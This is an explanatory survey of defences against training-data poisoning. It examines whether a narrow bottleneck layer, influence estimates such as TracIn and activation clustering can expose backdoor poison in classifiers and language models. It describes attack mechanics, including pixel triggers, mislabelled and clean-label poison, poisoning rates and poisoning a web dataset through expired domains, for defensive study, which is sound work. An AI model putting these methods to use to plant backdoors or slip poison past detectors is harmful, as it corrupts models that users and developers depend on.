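# Bottleneck layers for detecting poisoned training data in neural classifiers

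## Poisoned training data and the proposal to inspect a narrow layer

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds or alters a small part of a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model has a fault. According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), the first known case was a 2006 attack on a system for generating signatures of computer worms. Developers are more exposed now because they train on unchecked material such as web pages and crowdsourced labels. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a demonstration that an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, a large collection of web images, by buying expired web domains that the collection still linked to.

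One possible defence is to design the network so that everything it computes passes through a layer with very few units. The developer then looks for training examples that produce unusual values in that layer. Whether this would work depends on several separate claims, one nearly certain and others doubtful.

### Classifiers, hidden layers and activations

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a small image classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs, assigns each image to one of ten classes, such as airplane, bird, cat or truck. Each class has 5,000 training images.

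A neural network does this work in stages, or layers. Each layer consists of units. A unit computes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on the resulting number. The layers between the image and the final result are called hidden layers, and the numbers a hidden layer produces for an image are called activations. A layer of width d has d units, so it produces d activations per image, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in d-dimensional space. In ResNet-18, a widely used image network, the last hidden layer has 512 units.

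The output layer then turns these activations into ten scores, one per class:

z(x) = W h(x) + b

Here h(x) is the vector of activations for image x, W is a matrix of learned weights with ten rows, and b is a vector of ten constants. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

Training adjusts all the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the scores fit the labels. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) writes the loss as a sum with one term per training example, in which the terms for poisoned examples have the same form as the rest. Ordinary training therefore does not mark which examples are poisoned.

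### Kinds of poisoning

The most important attack here is the backdoor. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, built several on CIFAR-10. In one, they placed a grey pixel near the bottom right corner of airplane images, labelled the images "bird" and added them to the training set. The pixel is the trigger and "bird" is the target class. As few as 250 poisoned images were enough to create the backdoor, a poisoning rate of about 5 percent of the target class, or 0.5 percent of the whole training set. The resulting networks classified 92 to 93 percent of ordinary test images correctly, as a network trained on clean data would, but they assigned about 90 percent of triggered test images to the target class, a figure called the attack success rate.

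A developer who checks only ordinary accuracy would see nothing wrong, but a person who looked through the images labelled "bird" might notice the problem, since 250 of them show airplanes.

Clean-label poisoning removes that clue. The attacker can alter examples but cannot choose their labels. This restriction is realistic in malware detection, for example, where anyone can submit a file but anti-virus software supplies the label. A clean-label backdoor puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class. Other clean-label attacks use no trigger. Instead, the attacker perturbs some training images slightly so that the trained model misclassifies one particular test image. NIST notes that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than backdoors with changed labels. Clean-label poisoned examples are also hard to spot by eye. Han and colleagues cite a trial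 in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86 percent of them.

An attacker may also want the model to perform badly overall. In an early attack on spam filters, poisoned spam containing long runs of words from legitimate email caused the filters to reject legitimate messages. This damage usually shows up in routine accuracy figures, so a defender has less need for a special layer to detect it.

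### What the attacker and the defender can do

Guo and his co-authors distinguish attackers who run the training from attackers who control only part of it. A narrow layer helps only against the second kind, because an attacker who runs the training, such as someone who sells a finished model, can leave the layer out or train the model so that its activations look normal.

The threat model is the one in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022), where the attacker can modify the training set at will but cannot change the network's structure or loss, and the defender controls training completely but has no separate clean examples. The defender can also read every activation but does not know whether the data are poisoned.

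Published papers make different assumptions about how much the attacker knows. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mostly assumes an attacker who has only the dataset. Tran and his co-authors allow the attacker to know the network's architecture and training algorithm. The second assumption is the prudent one for a defence based on architecture, because an attacker who knows about the narrow layer can design poison to account for it.

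### The inspection procedure

Suppose the defender has the CIFAR-10 training set with its 250 mislabelled airplanes, 50,250 images in all. The defender picks a small width k, say 16, and inserts a layer of 16 units, called the bottleneck layer, between the 512-unit hidden layer and the output layer.

No connection may bypass the bottleneck layer. This restriction matters for ResNets, which have many skip connections that add the input of a block of layers to the block's output. If the bottleneck layer sits inside such a block, the block's input bypasses it unchanged, and the trigger's effect can bypass it too. Experiments by Zhu and colleagues give some evidence that it would. They gave an image network a second, two-layer path running directly from the input to the classifier, and trained the whole network on CIFAR-10 under five different attacks. In the early epochs (passes through the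 training data), the short path had a higher attack success rate than the main network and lower accuracy on clean images. Their defense lets the short path learn the backdoor and then discards that path. For a defender who inspects a layer in the main network, the same tendency would be a serious problem, because the backdoor could bypass that layer. Their path was much simpler than the main network, so a ResNet's own skip connections may not behave the same way, but it is safer to put the bottleneck layer after the last block, where no skip connection spans it.

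*Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (2023) observes that most detectors examine a layer in that position, just before the fully connected ones, but questions whether poisoned and clean examples always differ most clearly there.

With the layer in place, the defender trains the network on all the data, including the poison. The defender then runs every training image through the trained network and records the bottleneck layer's activations, producing a table with 50,250 rows and 16 columns.

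The next step is to sort the rows by label and compare images only within a class. Birds and trucks should have different activations, and across the whole table this legitimate difference would hide most others. The rows labelled "bird" include 5,000 photographs of birds and 250 of airplanes with a grey pixel, and the network has learned to classify nearly all of them as birds. The defender needs the 250 to stand out from the other rows, but the proposal does not specify how to measure how unusual a row is. The defender could compute each row's distance from the class average or borrow a method from an existing detector. Activation clustering splits a class into two groups and flags the smaller, while spectral signatures score examples along the direction in which the class varies most.

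Finally the defender deletes the oddest examples and trains again from random weights, since deleting an example does nothing to weights that training has already adjusted. (The second network need not contain the bottleneck layer. A defender could use a narrow network for screening and an ordinary one for the job itself, at the risk that any poison left over would then act on the wider network.)

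Deleting suspected examples also removes clean data. Tran and his co-authors assume an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples. Because they do not know which class is the target, they remove one and a half times that number from every class. With a limit of 250, this means deleting 375 images from each of ten classes, or 3,750 in total. At least 3,500 of these would be clean, about 7 percent of the training set.

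### The argument in four premises

The case for the defence comes down to this:

1. Whatever a poisoned example does to the output must pass through the layer.
2. Poisoned examples reach the target class by a different route from clean ones, so their activations differ.
3. The difference is easier to find among few units than among many.
4. What stands out is poison, and poison stands out.

For any given input, premise 1 follows from the architecture. If every path passes through the bottleneck layer, the scores depend on the image only through the layer's k activations, so two images with the same activations must receive the same scores. If the network classifies an image of an airplane as "airplane" but classifies the same image with a grey pixel added as "bird", the pixel must have changed the layer's activations.

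Premise 1 guarantees only that the 16 activations differ between the airplane with the pixel and the airplane without it, but the defender is comparing the airplane with birds. A triggered airplane whose activations exactly matched those of an ordinary bird would satisfy premise 1, and the defender could not detect it.

Premise 2 has to exclude that case, and it is an empirical claim. The usual reason for believing it comes from Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. A network classifies an ordinary bird as a bird because of features it has learned to associate with birds, but it classifies the triggered airplane as a bird because of airplane features together with the trigger. Chen and colleagues expect this difference to be visible in the activations. *Poison as a Cure* (2019) analyzes a toy network with three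 hidden units, two of which respond to normal features and the third to the poison. For the network to classify poisoned examples as the attacker wants, the third unit's weight must be much larger than the other two, and poisoned inputs then have a different profile of activations. The example illustrates what the defender hopes to find in a narrow layer, but it gives the poison its own unit by construction, which leaves open the important question of whether training would do the same when units are scarce.

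One reason to believe premise 3 is that distances become worse at separating near points from far ones as the number of dimensions grows. Chen and colleagues therefore compress the activations before they look for clusters. They do this after the network has learned at full width, whereas a bottleneck layer compresses during training, so training determines which differences remain. By contrast, Han and colleagues argue that clean-label poison differs from clean data by such small perturbations that any representation able to expose it must keep fine detail, and must therefore have many dimensions. Their argument concerns general-purpose features from a network that never trained on the poison, so it may not fully apply to a backdoored classifier, which has learned to respond to the trigger. Still, it makes premise 3 look like a conjecture, more so for clean-label poisoning than for mislabelled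 airplanes.

Premise 4 claims both that poisoned examples stand out and that clean ones do not, and either claim could be false on its own. The defender throws away good data if clean examples also stand out, as a bird photographed from an odd angle might, and fails to remove the backdoor if poisoned examples do not stand out. NIST found that existing methods for cleaning training data work better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of the data, and worse against stealthy attacks.

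### Other bottlenecks

The word "bottleneck" has several other uses in machine learning. *Information Blackhole* (2026) summarises the information bottleneck as a training principle that trades off how much a representation retains about the input against how much it retains about the task. The principle limits information without limiting the number of units. A wide layer can carry very little information, and a few units can carry a great deal if their values are finely graded. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) uses the principle to analyse how backdoors form.

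In a concept bottleneck model, each unit of the bottleneck layer represents a named concept, and every training example is labelled with concept values as well as a class. The units of the layer proposed here have no assigned meaning. Concept bottleneck models can still be backdoored. *CAT* (2024) describes a backdoor triggered by a pattern of concept values, and *Guarding the Gate* (2024) offers a defence against it.

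An autoencoder also squeezes data through a narrow middle layer, but it is trained to reconstruct its input, and a detector built on one flags examples that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. A classifier isn't trained to reconstruct its input, so its bottleneck layer may lose any information that doesn't help pick the class.

### The search for a direct test

There appears to be no published trial of this defence. A dozen or so differently worded literature searches found no paper that builds a deliberately narrow layer into a classifier, trains the classifier on poisoned data and looks for the poison in that layer. The evidence for and against the defence comes from related work.

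The method most similar to this proposal is the detector of Han and colleagues, which reduces the 512 activations of a ResNet-18 to 256, a number they chose with detection in mind. On CIFAR-10 they found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every test without a trigger, while discarding no more than about 2 percent of the training set. But 256 units is not very few, and the narrower layer belongs to a separate network, which they trained on different images. They also compare each suspect image with 22 images that an expert has already verified, two of them as poison. The classifier under attack does not run through the narrower layer, so their result does not depend on premise 1.

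Several groups have changed a network's structure to trap a backdoor, as Zhu and colleagues do with their short path. *Setting the Trap* (2023) attaches a decoy classifier to the lower layers of a language model, and *Trap and Replace* (2022) traps the backdoor in a part of the network that the defender can replace using a small clean dataset. *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (2025) inserts an extra layer to filter out the effects of poison, but does not inspect individual training examples. Szabo (2025), in *Evasion Resilience in Variational Bottleneck Injected Deep ...*, tested inserted information-limiting bottlenecks against evasion attacks, in which the attacker manipulates inputs to a finished model rather than its training data.

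Computing time can hardly explain the gap. Han and colleagues trained their ResNet-18 in about half an hour on a single graphics card. A first test of the narrow layer would need little more than a few dozen such runs, with the same poisoned images and a different k each time.

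## How a training example influences predictions through a narrow layer

Premise 1 holds when a trained network processes an image, because the scores depend only on the k activations. But a poisoned example does its damage during training, by changing the weights that the network later applies to other images. Whether the defender can infer that effect from the activations depends on how one measures the effect of a training example.

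### Leave-one-out influence

The most direct measure is to train the network twice, with the example and without it. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, define the leave-one-out influence of training example i on test input j as

influence(i, j) = L(j; trained without i) − L(j; trained on everything)

where L is the loss on j. A positive value means that the example lowers the loss on j.

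The loss requires a label for j. To trace the backdoor from the CIFAR-10 example, j should be an airplane with the grey pixel, labeled "bird", which is the answer the attacker wants. With the label "airplane", the poisoned images would have negative influence, because they make that answer less likely. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) similarly compares four possible queries for a poisoned language model, Qwen3-8B, and only the query that combines the trigger with the harmful answer matches the behavior that the poison induced.

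To measure the influence of each of 50,250 images exactly, the defender would have to train 50,251 networks, which at half an hour each would take one graphics card almost three years. The initial weights and the order of the examples also vary randomly between runs, so a difference between two runs may be due to chance. Halving the error of the estimate takes about four times as many runs.

Backdoors pose a worse problem. If the defender removes one of the 250 airplanes with a grey pixel, the backdoor probably survives because 249 remain. Each poisoned image then has a leave-one-out influence near zero, although together they create the backdoor. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) raises this objection for duplicates in general. The defender needs the influence of the whole group, but measuring it directly requires knowing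 which images belong to the group.

### Two approximations

Influence functions avoid retraining by asking how the trained weights would shift if one example counted slightly more in the loss. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them from statistics to modern machine learning. Their estimate of the leave-one-out change is

influence(i, j) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(j)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(i)

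Here n is the number of training examples. The gradient ∇L(i) lists how fast the loss on example i changes with each weight, and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. H⁻¹ increases the influence of an example whose gradient points in a direction that few other examples share, since the weights can move that way without raising the loss on the other examples much. This might well increase the influence of training images with a trigger that no ordinary image contains.

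The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of a strictly convex loss, which is false for deep networks. The estimate can still be useful. Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between the predicted and actual changes in loss for an image network that had not converged, though the network had only 2,616 weights.

TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, follows training itself. A gradient step on example i with step size η changes the weights by −η∇L(i). To a first approximation, this lowers the loss on j by η times the dot product of the two gradients. Adding up the steps that used example i gives

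TracIn(i, j) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇Lₜ(i) · ∇Lₜ(j)

The approximation is good for small steps. On handwritten digits, it correlated at 0.978 with the actual change in loss. TracIn needs no Hessian or retraining, and it credits each of the 250 near-copies for the training steps that used it. In practice, one computes the gradients only at a few saved checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that this may make the estimate less accurate.

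### The gradient of the output layer

Let h be the vector of k activations in the bottleneck layer, directly before the output layer, so that the scores are z = Wh + b. Softmax turns the scores into a vector of probabilities p. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is −log of the probability that p gives to the labelled class. If y is the one-hot label, a vector with 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, then the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores is p − y.

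A small increase in the weight from unit m to class c raises the score of class c by that increase times the activation of unit m. By the chain rule, the gradient for that weight is therefore the error for class c times the activation of unit m. For the whole matrix,

∂L/∂W = (p − y)hᵀ

To get the gradient product of training example i and test input j, one multiplies matching entries of their two matrices and adds the results. The sum separates into two factors:

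[(pᵢ − yᵢ) · (pⱼ − yⱼ)] × [hᵢ · hⱼ]

Garima and colleagues derive the same factorization for any fully connected layer. The first bracket is the error factor and the second is the activation product. (The constants b add one more term, equal to the error factor alone.)

This expression depends on the training example only through its label, its activations and its predicted probabilities, and the network computes those probabilities from the activations. So at each step an example affects the output layer only through its label and its k activations. This extends premise 1 to training, and it holds exactly for the output layer. But it holds equally for an ordinary layer with 512 units, so it is not a reason to prefer a narrow one.

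Take a layer with k = 2. A clean bird has activations (3, 0.2), a poisoned airplane labelled "bird" has (0.5, 4), and a triggered test airplane has (0.4, 3.5). The activation products with the test input are:

- clean: 3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 1.9
- poisoned: 0.5 × 0.4 + 4 × 3.5 = 14.2

The error factor then sets the sign and scale of the gradient product. Suppose the only classes are airplane and bird, and let e be the probability that the network assigns to the wrong class. For two examples labelled "bird", the error factor is 2eᵢeⱼ. If e is 0.5 for all three images, the factor is 0.5 and the gradient products are 0.95 for the clean bird and 7.1 for the poisoned airplane. A clean airplane with its correct label would have a negative error factor, so if activations are positive, training on it would work against the backdoor.

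The sevenfold gap requires a triggered test input, which a defender screening training data does not have. The defender can instead use self-influence, the influence of an example on its own loss. The activation products are then 16.25 for the poisoned airplane and 9.04 for the clean bird, less than a twofold difference.

Self-influence finds ordinary labelling mistakes. Garima and colleagues changed 10 percent of the labels in CIFAR-10 and ranked the images by self-influence, computed from the last layer only. The top fifth of the ranking contained over 80 percent of the mislabelled images, compared with less than 50 percent for influence functions and another earlier method. But those mistakes had no common trigger, so the network had to fit them more or less one by one. Backdoor poison is easier to fit, which affects the error factor.

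### Influence through the weights below the layer

With k = 16 and ten classes, the output layer has 160 weights, while a ResNet-18 has about 11 million in total. Poisoned examples change the others too. For the weights θ below the bottleneck layer, the gradient is

∂L/∂θ = JᵀWᵀ(p − y)

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the k activations with respect to θ. The error does pass back through the layer as only k numbers, Wᵀ(p − y). But J depends on the image and on every layer below, and the activations do not determine it. Two examples with the same label and the same activations have identical gradients in the output layer and possibly very different ones further down.

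A backdoor depends on these lower weights. The worked example assumes that a grey pixel already produces a value of about 4 in the second unit. In a network trained from scratch, training has to adjust the lower layers to produce that value, and the output-layer formula omits a training example's influence on those layers.

In one experiment, Koh and Liang froze every layer of an image network except the last, so training examples could not influence predictions by changing the lower layers. They trained the last layer on 1,800 images to tell dogs from fish. By altering a single training image too slightly to see, they could flip the network's prediction on 335 of 591 test images, attacking each one separately. In pixels, the change was less than 1 percent of the average distance between a training image and the center of its class. In the final features, which are the input to the trainable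 layer, it was about as large as the corresponding average distance. Koh and Liang conclude that a defender might detect such attacks by examining the features. This is encouraging for the proposal, but the poison could act only through those features because the lower layers were frozen.

When all layers train, the last one may be a poor place to measure influence. In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) ranked a news classifier's training examples by TracIn scores from different layers. Retraining without the examples ranked highest by first-layer scores lowered the output for the correct class by 0.077 on average, compared with 0.016 for last-layer scores. They attribute this difference to logic that examples share in later layers. The average cosine similarity between two examples' gradients was 0.035 in the first layer and 0.23 in the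 last, so gradients in the last layer distinguish less between examples. The study used clean text, and an image backdoor could behave differently.

### Influence that fades after the poison is fitted

The error factor causes a second problem. Suppose that late in training the network fits both the poisoned airplane and the triggered test image almost perfectly, with e = 0.01, while the clean bird is a difficult photograph with e = 0.2. If the activations are as before, the gradient products become:

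- clean: 2 × 0.2 × 0.01 × 1.9 = 0.0076
- poisoned: 2 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 14.2 = 0.0028

The clean bird now ranks higher, although the backdoor is fully in place.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) called this the low-loss penalty in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* and demonstrated it with a deliberately easy test. They trained 30 networks on 10,000 images of frogs and airplanes, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". Networks trained without the zeros misclassified them about half the time. Networks trained with them always classified a new zero as an airplane, so the 150 examples were responsible. Yet none of four standard estimators consistently ranked the zeros among the five most influential examples, and influence functions ranked frogs highest. The loss on the zeros was usually several orders of magnitude below the loss on the photographs.

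Renormalized influence corrects this by dividing each gradient by its length before taking the dot product, so only the gradients' directions matter. Applying it to TracIn with checkpoints gives a score called gradient aggregated similarity (GAS). In the worked example, using the output layer alone, the error factor becomes exactly 1 for any two examples labelled "bird", and the activation product becomes a cosine. The poisoned airplane then scores 1.00 and the clean bird 0.18, however small the errors are. In the test with zeros, the five top-ranked examples were consistently zeros after the correction.

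Hammoudeh and Lowd also dealt with the missing test input. Their defender does not know the trigger but has a set of test inputs that might include a target of the attack. For each input, the defender computes the influence of every training example and checks whether an unusual number are extremely influential. After picking the most suspicious input, the defender deletes its most influential training examples, retrains, and repeats until the prediction on that input changes. To measure the deletion step by itself, they started from a randomly chosen true target:

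| Attack | Poisoning rate (whole set) | Poison removed | Clean data removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in spoken digits | 1% | 98.4% | 0.07% |
| Backdoor in CIFAR-10 images | 1.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% |
| Poisoned movie-review text, no trigger | 0.07% | 99.6% | 0.02% |
| Clean-label poisoned images, no trigger | 0.2% | 65.1% | 0.02% |

The procedure continues until the attack fails on the chosen target, so its effect on other triggered inputs is more informative. On those inputs, the attack success rate fell from 100 to 4.7 percent for speech and from 90.5 to 11.9 percent for images. Hammoudeh and Lowd expect the method to work less well when there are very few poisoned examples, or when they make up about 10 percent of the data and no longer count as outliers.

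These results came from networks of ordinary width and used gradients from every layer. In two image backdoors, the first convolutional layer and the final linear layer held 0.04 percent of the weights but accounted for more than half of the length of the target's gradient. Which of the two layers dominated depended on the trigger. A defender who looks only at the final layer could therefore miss most of the signal for one trigger and catch it for another.

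### Recent work on tracing poison

Work since 2025 has moved to language models, where full gradients take a lot of computation. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on data containing a backdoor, then traced triggered outputs back to the training examples. Their method, RepT, represents each example by joining one layer's activations to the gradient of the loss with respect to those activations, and compares examples by cosine similarity. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, RepT scored 1.000 on Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.062 for TracIn and 0.060 for influence functions. Results were similar for the other two models.

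RepT provides the best evidence that a single layer can hold enough information to identify poison. It also suggests a way to avoid giving low scores to training examples that the model fits well. TracIn's output-layer formula multiplies the error by the activations, so these examples score near zero. RepT's similarity adds an activation term to a gradient term, so the activations still count when a training example's gradient vanishes. But RepT starts from a known triggered query, and the layers it uses are thousands of units wide.

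Other recent methods also start from a query. *Daunce* (2025) traces outputs to training examples using the model's uncertainty, and works even without access to the weights. In tests that included OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini, the training examples it ranked highest for triggered queries consistently included backdoored ones. In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) score a subset of the training data by how much less certain a prediction becomes without it. They recovered the poisoned examples in controlled backdoor attacks. They argue that adding up individual scores over-counts near-duplicates, which is a flaw when explaining a prediction but may not matter to a defender who wants to delete all 250 copies of a trigger.

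### Unusual activations without unusual influence, and the reverse

The narrow-layer proposal doesn't require a triggered query, which would make it more convenient than these methods. However, it measures how unusual an example's activations are rather than the example's influence on predictions.

Suppose a clean photograph of a bird has activations (9, 0.1), three times the usual value in the first unit. If the network classifies it confidently from early in training, its error and gradient are near zero. A detector based on distance from the class average would flag the photograph, but removing it would change almost nothing. Containing the trigger doesn't prove that an example is influential either. In the Qwen3-8B experiments in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, the attack success rate was 5 percent after retraining without the harmful poison, but 81 percent after retraining without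 harmless examples that contained the trigger. A detector that responded to the trigger alone could flag both groups.

The reverse case is more dangerous: a poisoned airplane image has exactly the same activations as an ordinary bird image. Both are labeled "bird", so their gradients in the output layer are also identical. The poisoned image's distinctive influence is all in the lower weights, where training on it and the other 249 poisoned images linked the pixel to the bird activations. Deleting the group and retraining would remove the backdoor, so the group has great influence despite its ordinary activations.

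## Why poisoned and clean examples separate inside a network

The poisoned airplanes can stand out only if training leaves their activations different from those of ordinary birds. The loss does not require this, because a network could fit all 5,250 images labelled "bird" perfectly while giving them identical activations. In practice, though, poisoned and clean examples usually separate. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) plots the activations of target-class examples from CIFAR-10 networks under a range of existing attacks, and the poisoned and clean examples form two clusters in each plot. Many detectors assume this separation.

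### Two explanations

Qi and colleagues describe two possible reasons, which they offer as complementary intuitions rather than tested theories.

One is that the network amplifies the trigger. A triggered airplane still has wings and a fuselage, and these features raise the score for "airplane". To classify the image as a bird, the network has to respond to the trigger strongly enough to outweigh them. Suppose that without the trigger the airplane score exceeds the bird score by a margin m, and that the trigger adds a vector δ to the activations. The prediction changes to "bird" when

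(w_bird − w_airplane) · δ > m

where w_bird and w_airplane are the rows of W for the two classes. If the trigger adds about the same δ to every image, the push has to exceed the largest margin, which is more than most images need. With margins of 4, 6 and 9, a push of 10 leaves the three images on the bird side by 6, 4 and 1.

Under amplification, a poisoned example should have the activations of its original class plus a large shift shared by all the poison. If the attacker put the trigger on both airplanes and trucks, the two kinds of poison would stay as far apart as airplanes and trucks normally are, so they could not both match the activations of clean birds. If the attacker used only airplanes, the shift could equal the difference between the average airplane and the average bird. The network would then classify a typical poisoned airplane as a bird, and the poisoned airplanes and clean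 birds would have the same average activations.

The other explanation is that the network learns a separate shortcut, which is to answer "bird" whenever the grey pixel is present, whatever else the image shows. This rule has little to do with recognising birds, so training need not produce the same activations for examples with the pixel and examples without it. If this explanation is right, the activations of poisoned examples should show little trace of their original class and should form one tight group. The network should also learn the poison early, because a fixed pixel is simpler than the shape of a bird.

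The explanations differ most on clean-label backdoors. In these attacks, the trigger appears in images of real birds, which have no airplane features for it to outweigh, so amplification gives little reason to expect separation. A shortcut could still form if the trigger is easier to learn than the birds' own features. Neither explanation predicts much for poison without a trigger. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025), a study of models that write software, similarly reports that activation clustering often depends on an explicit trigger.

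### How activation clustering works

Chen and colleagues designed activation clustering to find backdoor poison without verified clean data. It starts like the narrow-layer procedure but uses the activations of an ordinary last hidden layer, and it also treats each class separately.

The defender reduces each example's activations to ten numbers with independent component analysis (ICA), which combines the activations so that the resulting numbers are as statistically independent as possible. Then k-means splits the class into two clusters. It places two centers among the points, assigns each point to the nearer center, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing.

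K-means always returns two clusters, even when the class is entirely clean, so Chen and colleagues propose three ways to decide whether a cluster is poisoned.

In the retraining test, the defender trains a new network without the cluster and uses it to classify the removed examples. If they are poison, it should assign most of them to their original class. The score is the number of examples classified as their label divided by the number classified as the most common other class, and a score below 1 marks the cluster as poisoned. For example, if the new network classifies 240 of the 250 triggered airplanes labelled "bird" as "airplane" and 5 as "bird", the score is 5/240, or about 0.02. In the experiments, poisoned clusters scored at most 0.13 and clean ones at least 3.5. Chen and colleagues consider this the best of the three tests, although it requires another training run. It should fail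 on clean-label backdoors, however, because a network trained without the triggered birds would probably still recognise them as birds.

Clean classes tended to split into two clusters of roughly equal size, and the most uneven split was 70/30. Poisoned classes split in proportion to the poison, for example 85/15 when 15% of the class was poisoned. A defender who assumes an upper limit on the poisoned share of a class can flag any cluster whose share of the class is below that limit.

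**Silhouette score.** For each example, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the other cluster. The silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

An average near 1 means the two clusters are tight and far apart, and an average near 0 means the split is largely arbitrary. Poisoned classes scored between 0.09 and 0.33, and clean ones between 0.07 and 0.11. The ranges overlap, and one class of traffic signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison, even though k-means had perfectly separated its poisoned examples from the clean ones.

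### The first tests

Chen and colleagues tried the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), American traffic signs (LISA) and film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes):

| Data | Trigger | Poisoned share of a class | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Inverted pixels in a corner | 10% | 99.97% | 99.96% |
| LISA | Yellow-note pattern on a stop sign | 15% and 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | A signature after the review | 10% | 100% | 100% |

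Accuracy here is the share of examples placed in the right cluster. The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, with recall, the share of poisoned examples that the method flags.

As a control, they clustered the raw MNIST pixels. At the same poisoning rate, the accuracy fell to 58.6 percent and the F1 score to 15.8 percent, so most of the difference came from what the network had learned. To check whether k-means would split a class by its natural variety instead of by poison, they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with triggered 4s, 5s and 6s. The method still separated poisoned from clean examples, with an F1 score of 99.7 percent.

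These were favorable conditions, with small inputs, fixed triggers and a lot of poison. On LISA, the attack failed when poison made up 10 percent or less of the target class. The 250 airplanes in the CIFAR-10 example make up less than 5 percent of their target class.

The MNIST attack also helps test the two explanations. It used one trigger for every digit and changed each poisoned example's label to the next digit, with 9 becoming 0. A pure shortcut, which uses only the trigger, could not fit these labels because the network also had to recognise the digit. The poisoned examples still separated from the clean ones, so separation does not require a pure shortcut.

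Chen and colleagues suggest a simpler reason why poisoned examples separate from clean ones. A poisoned example largely resembles its original class, which the network must distinguish from the target class to classify clean examples correctly. Nothing in training requires it to tell members of the same class apart. In their plots, the triggered 4s, 5s and 6s lay close to clean 4s, 5s and 6s, while the 7s, 8s and 9s in the merged class were much less distinct from each other. This fits amplification better than a shortcut, because the positions of the triggered digits still clearly reflected their original class.

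Their explanation implies that clean-label poison should be harder to separate, because it comes from the target class itself. In *CSC*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran activation clustering against two clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10. It found 57 percent of the poison in one and 14 percent in the other, and at least 94 percent of the examples it flagged in each case were clean.

Speech is another difficult case. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) applies activation clustering to speech language models at a poisoning rate of 5 percent. In one attack, the poisoned examples form no apparent cluster when plotted along the directions of greatest variance. They could still differ from the clean examples in some other direction, but k-means would probably struggle to find that difference.

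The rule for deciding which clusters to flag is still a weak point. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), on medical images, flags the smaller cluster only if it contains at most 35 percent of the class. Without this limit, the method would flag part of every clean class. But in Chen and colleagues' tests, two clean MNIST classes split 70/30, so the 35 percent rule would have flagged the smaller cluster in each.

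### Compressing before clustering

Chen and colleagues reduced each example to ten numbers to keep distances informative, and theirs is the early method most similar to the bottleneck layer. They found that ICA worked better than principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance, and that six, ten or fourteen components gave about the same results. As few as six numbers per example were therefore enough to expose the poison, which is encouraging for a layer of 16 units.

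However, activation clustering computes its ten numbers separately for each class. For the class "bird", they describe how images labelled "bird" differ from each other, and the presence of a trigger is one such difference. A bottleneck layer has 16 units shared by all ten classes, and differences among images with the same label don't directly help the output layer classify them. Activation clustering shows that a few numbers can capture the difference between poisoned and clean images, but not that training would preserve it in a few units.

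### The depth at which the difference appears

Chen and colleagues used the last hidden layer because the early layers respond to simple visual features that are of little use for detecting poison. On MNIST, detection improved when they used only the last hidden layer. Most later detectors also use this layer.

In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li tested that choice with six attacks. They trained ResNet-18 and a smaller network, MobileNetV2, on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. At every layer, they averaged the activations of some clean test images from the target class, then measured how similar this average was to the activations of other clean test images from that class and of triggered test images that the network assigned to it.

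In the second half of the network, the clean images began to approach the average while the triggered ones remained far from it. A few layers later, the trigger took effect and the triggered images caught up. The gap was therefore widest at an intermediate layer, which Jebreel et al. call the critical layer. The two groups looked similar again by the end of the feature-extracting layers in MobileNetV2 on GTSRB, with a small square as the trigger.

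With that network and attack, activation clustering caught 0.3 percent of triggered images when it used the usual layer and 96.3 percent when it used the layers around the critical one. It falsely flagged about 8 percent of clean images in both cases.

They also ran their own detector on single layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The detector flags an image whose similarity to the clean average is unusually low. The table gives the share of triggered images the detector caught under two attacks: WaNet, which warps the image slightly, and IAD, which generates a different trigger for each image.

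| Layer | WaNet | IAD |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.0% | 78.7% |
| 7 | 68.8% | 88.8% |
| 8 | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| 9 (last block) | 59.8% | 99.1% |
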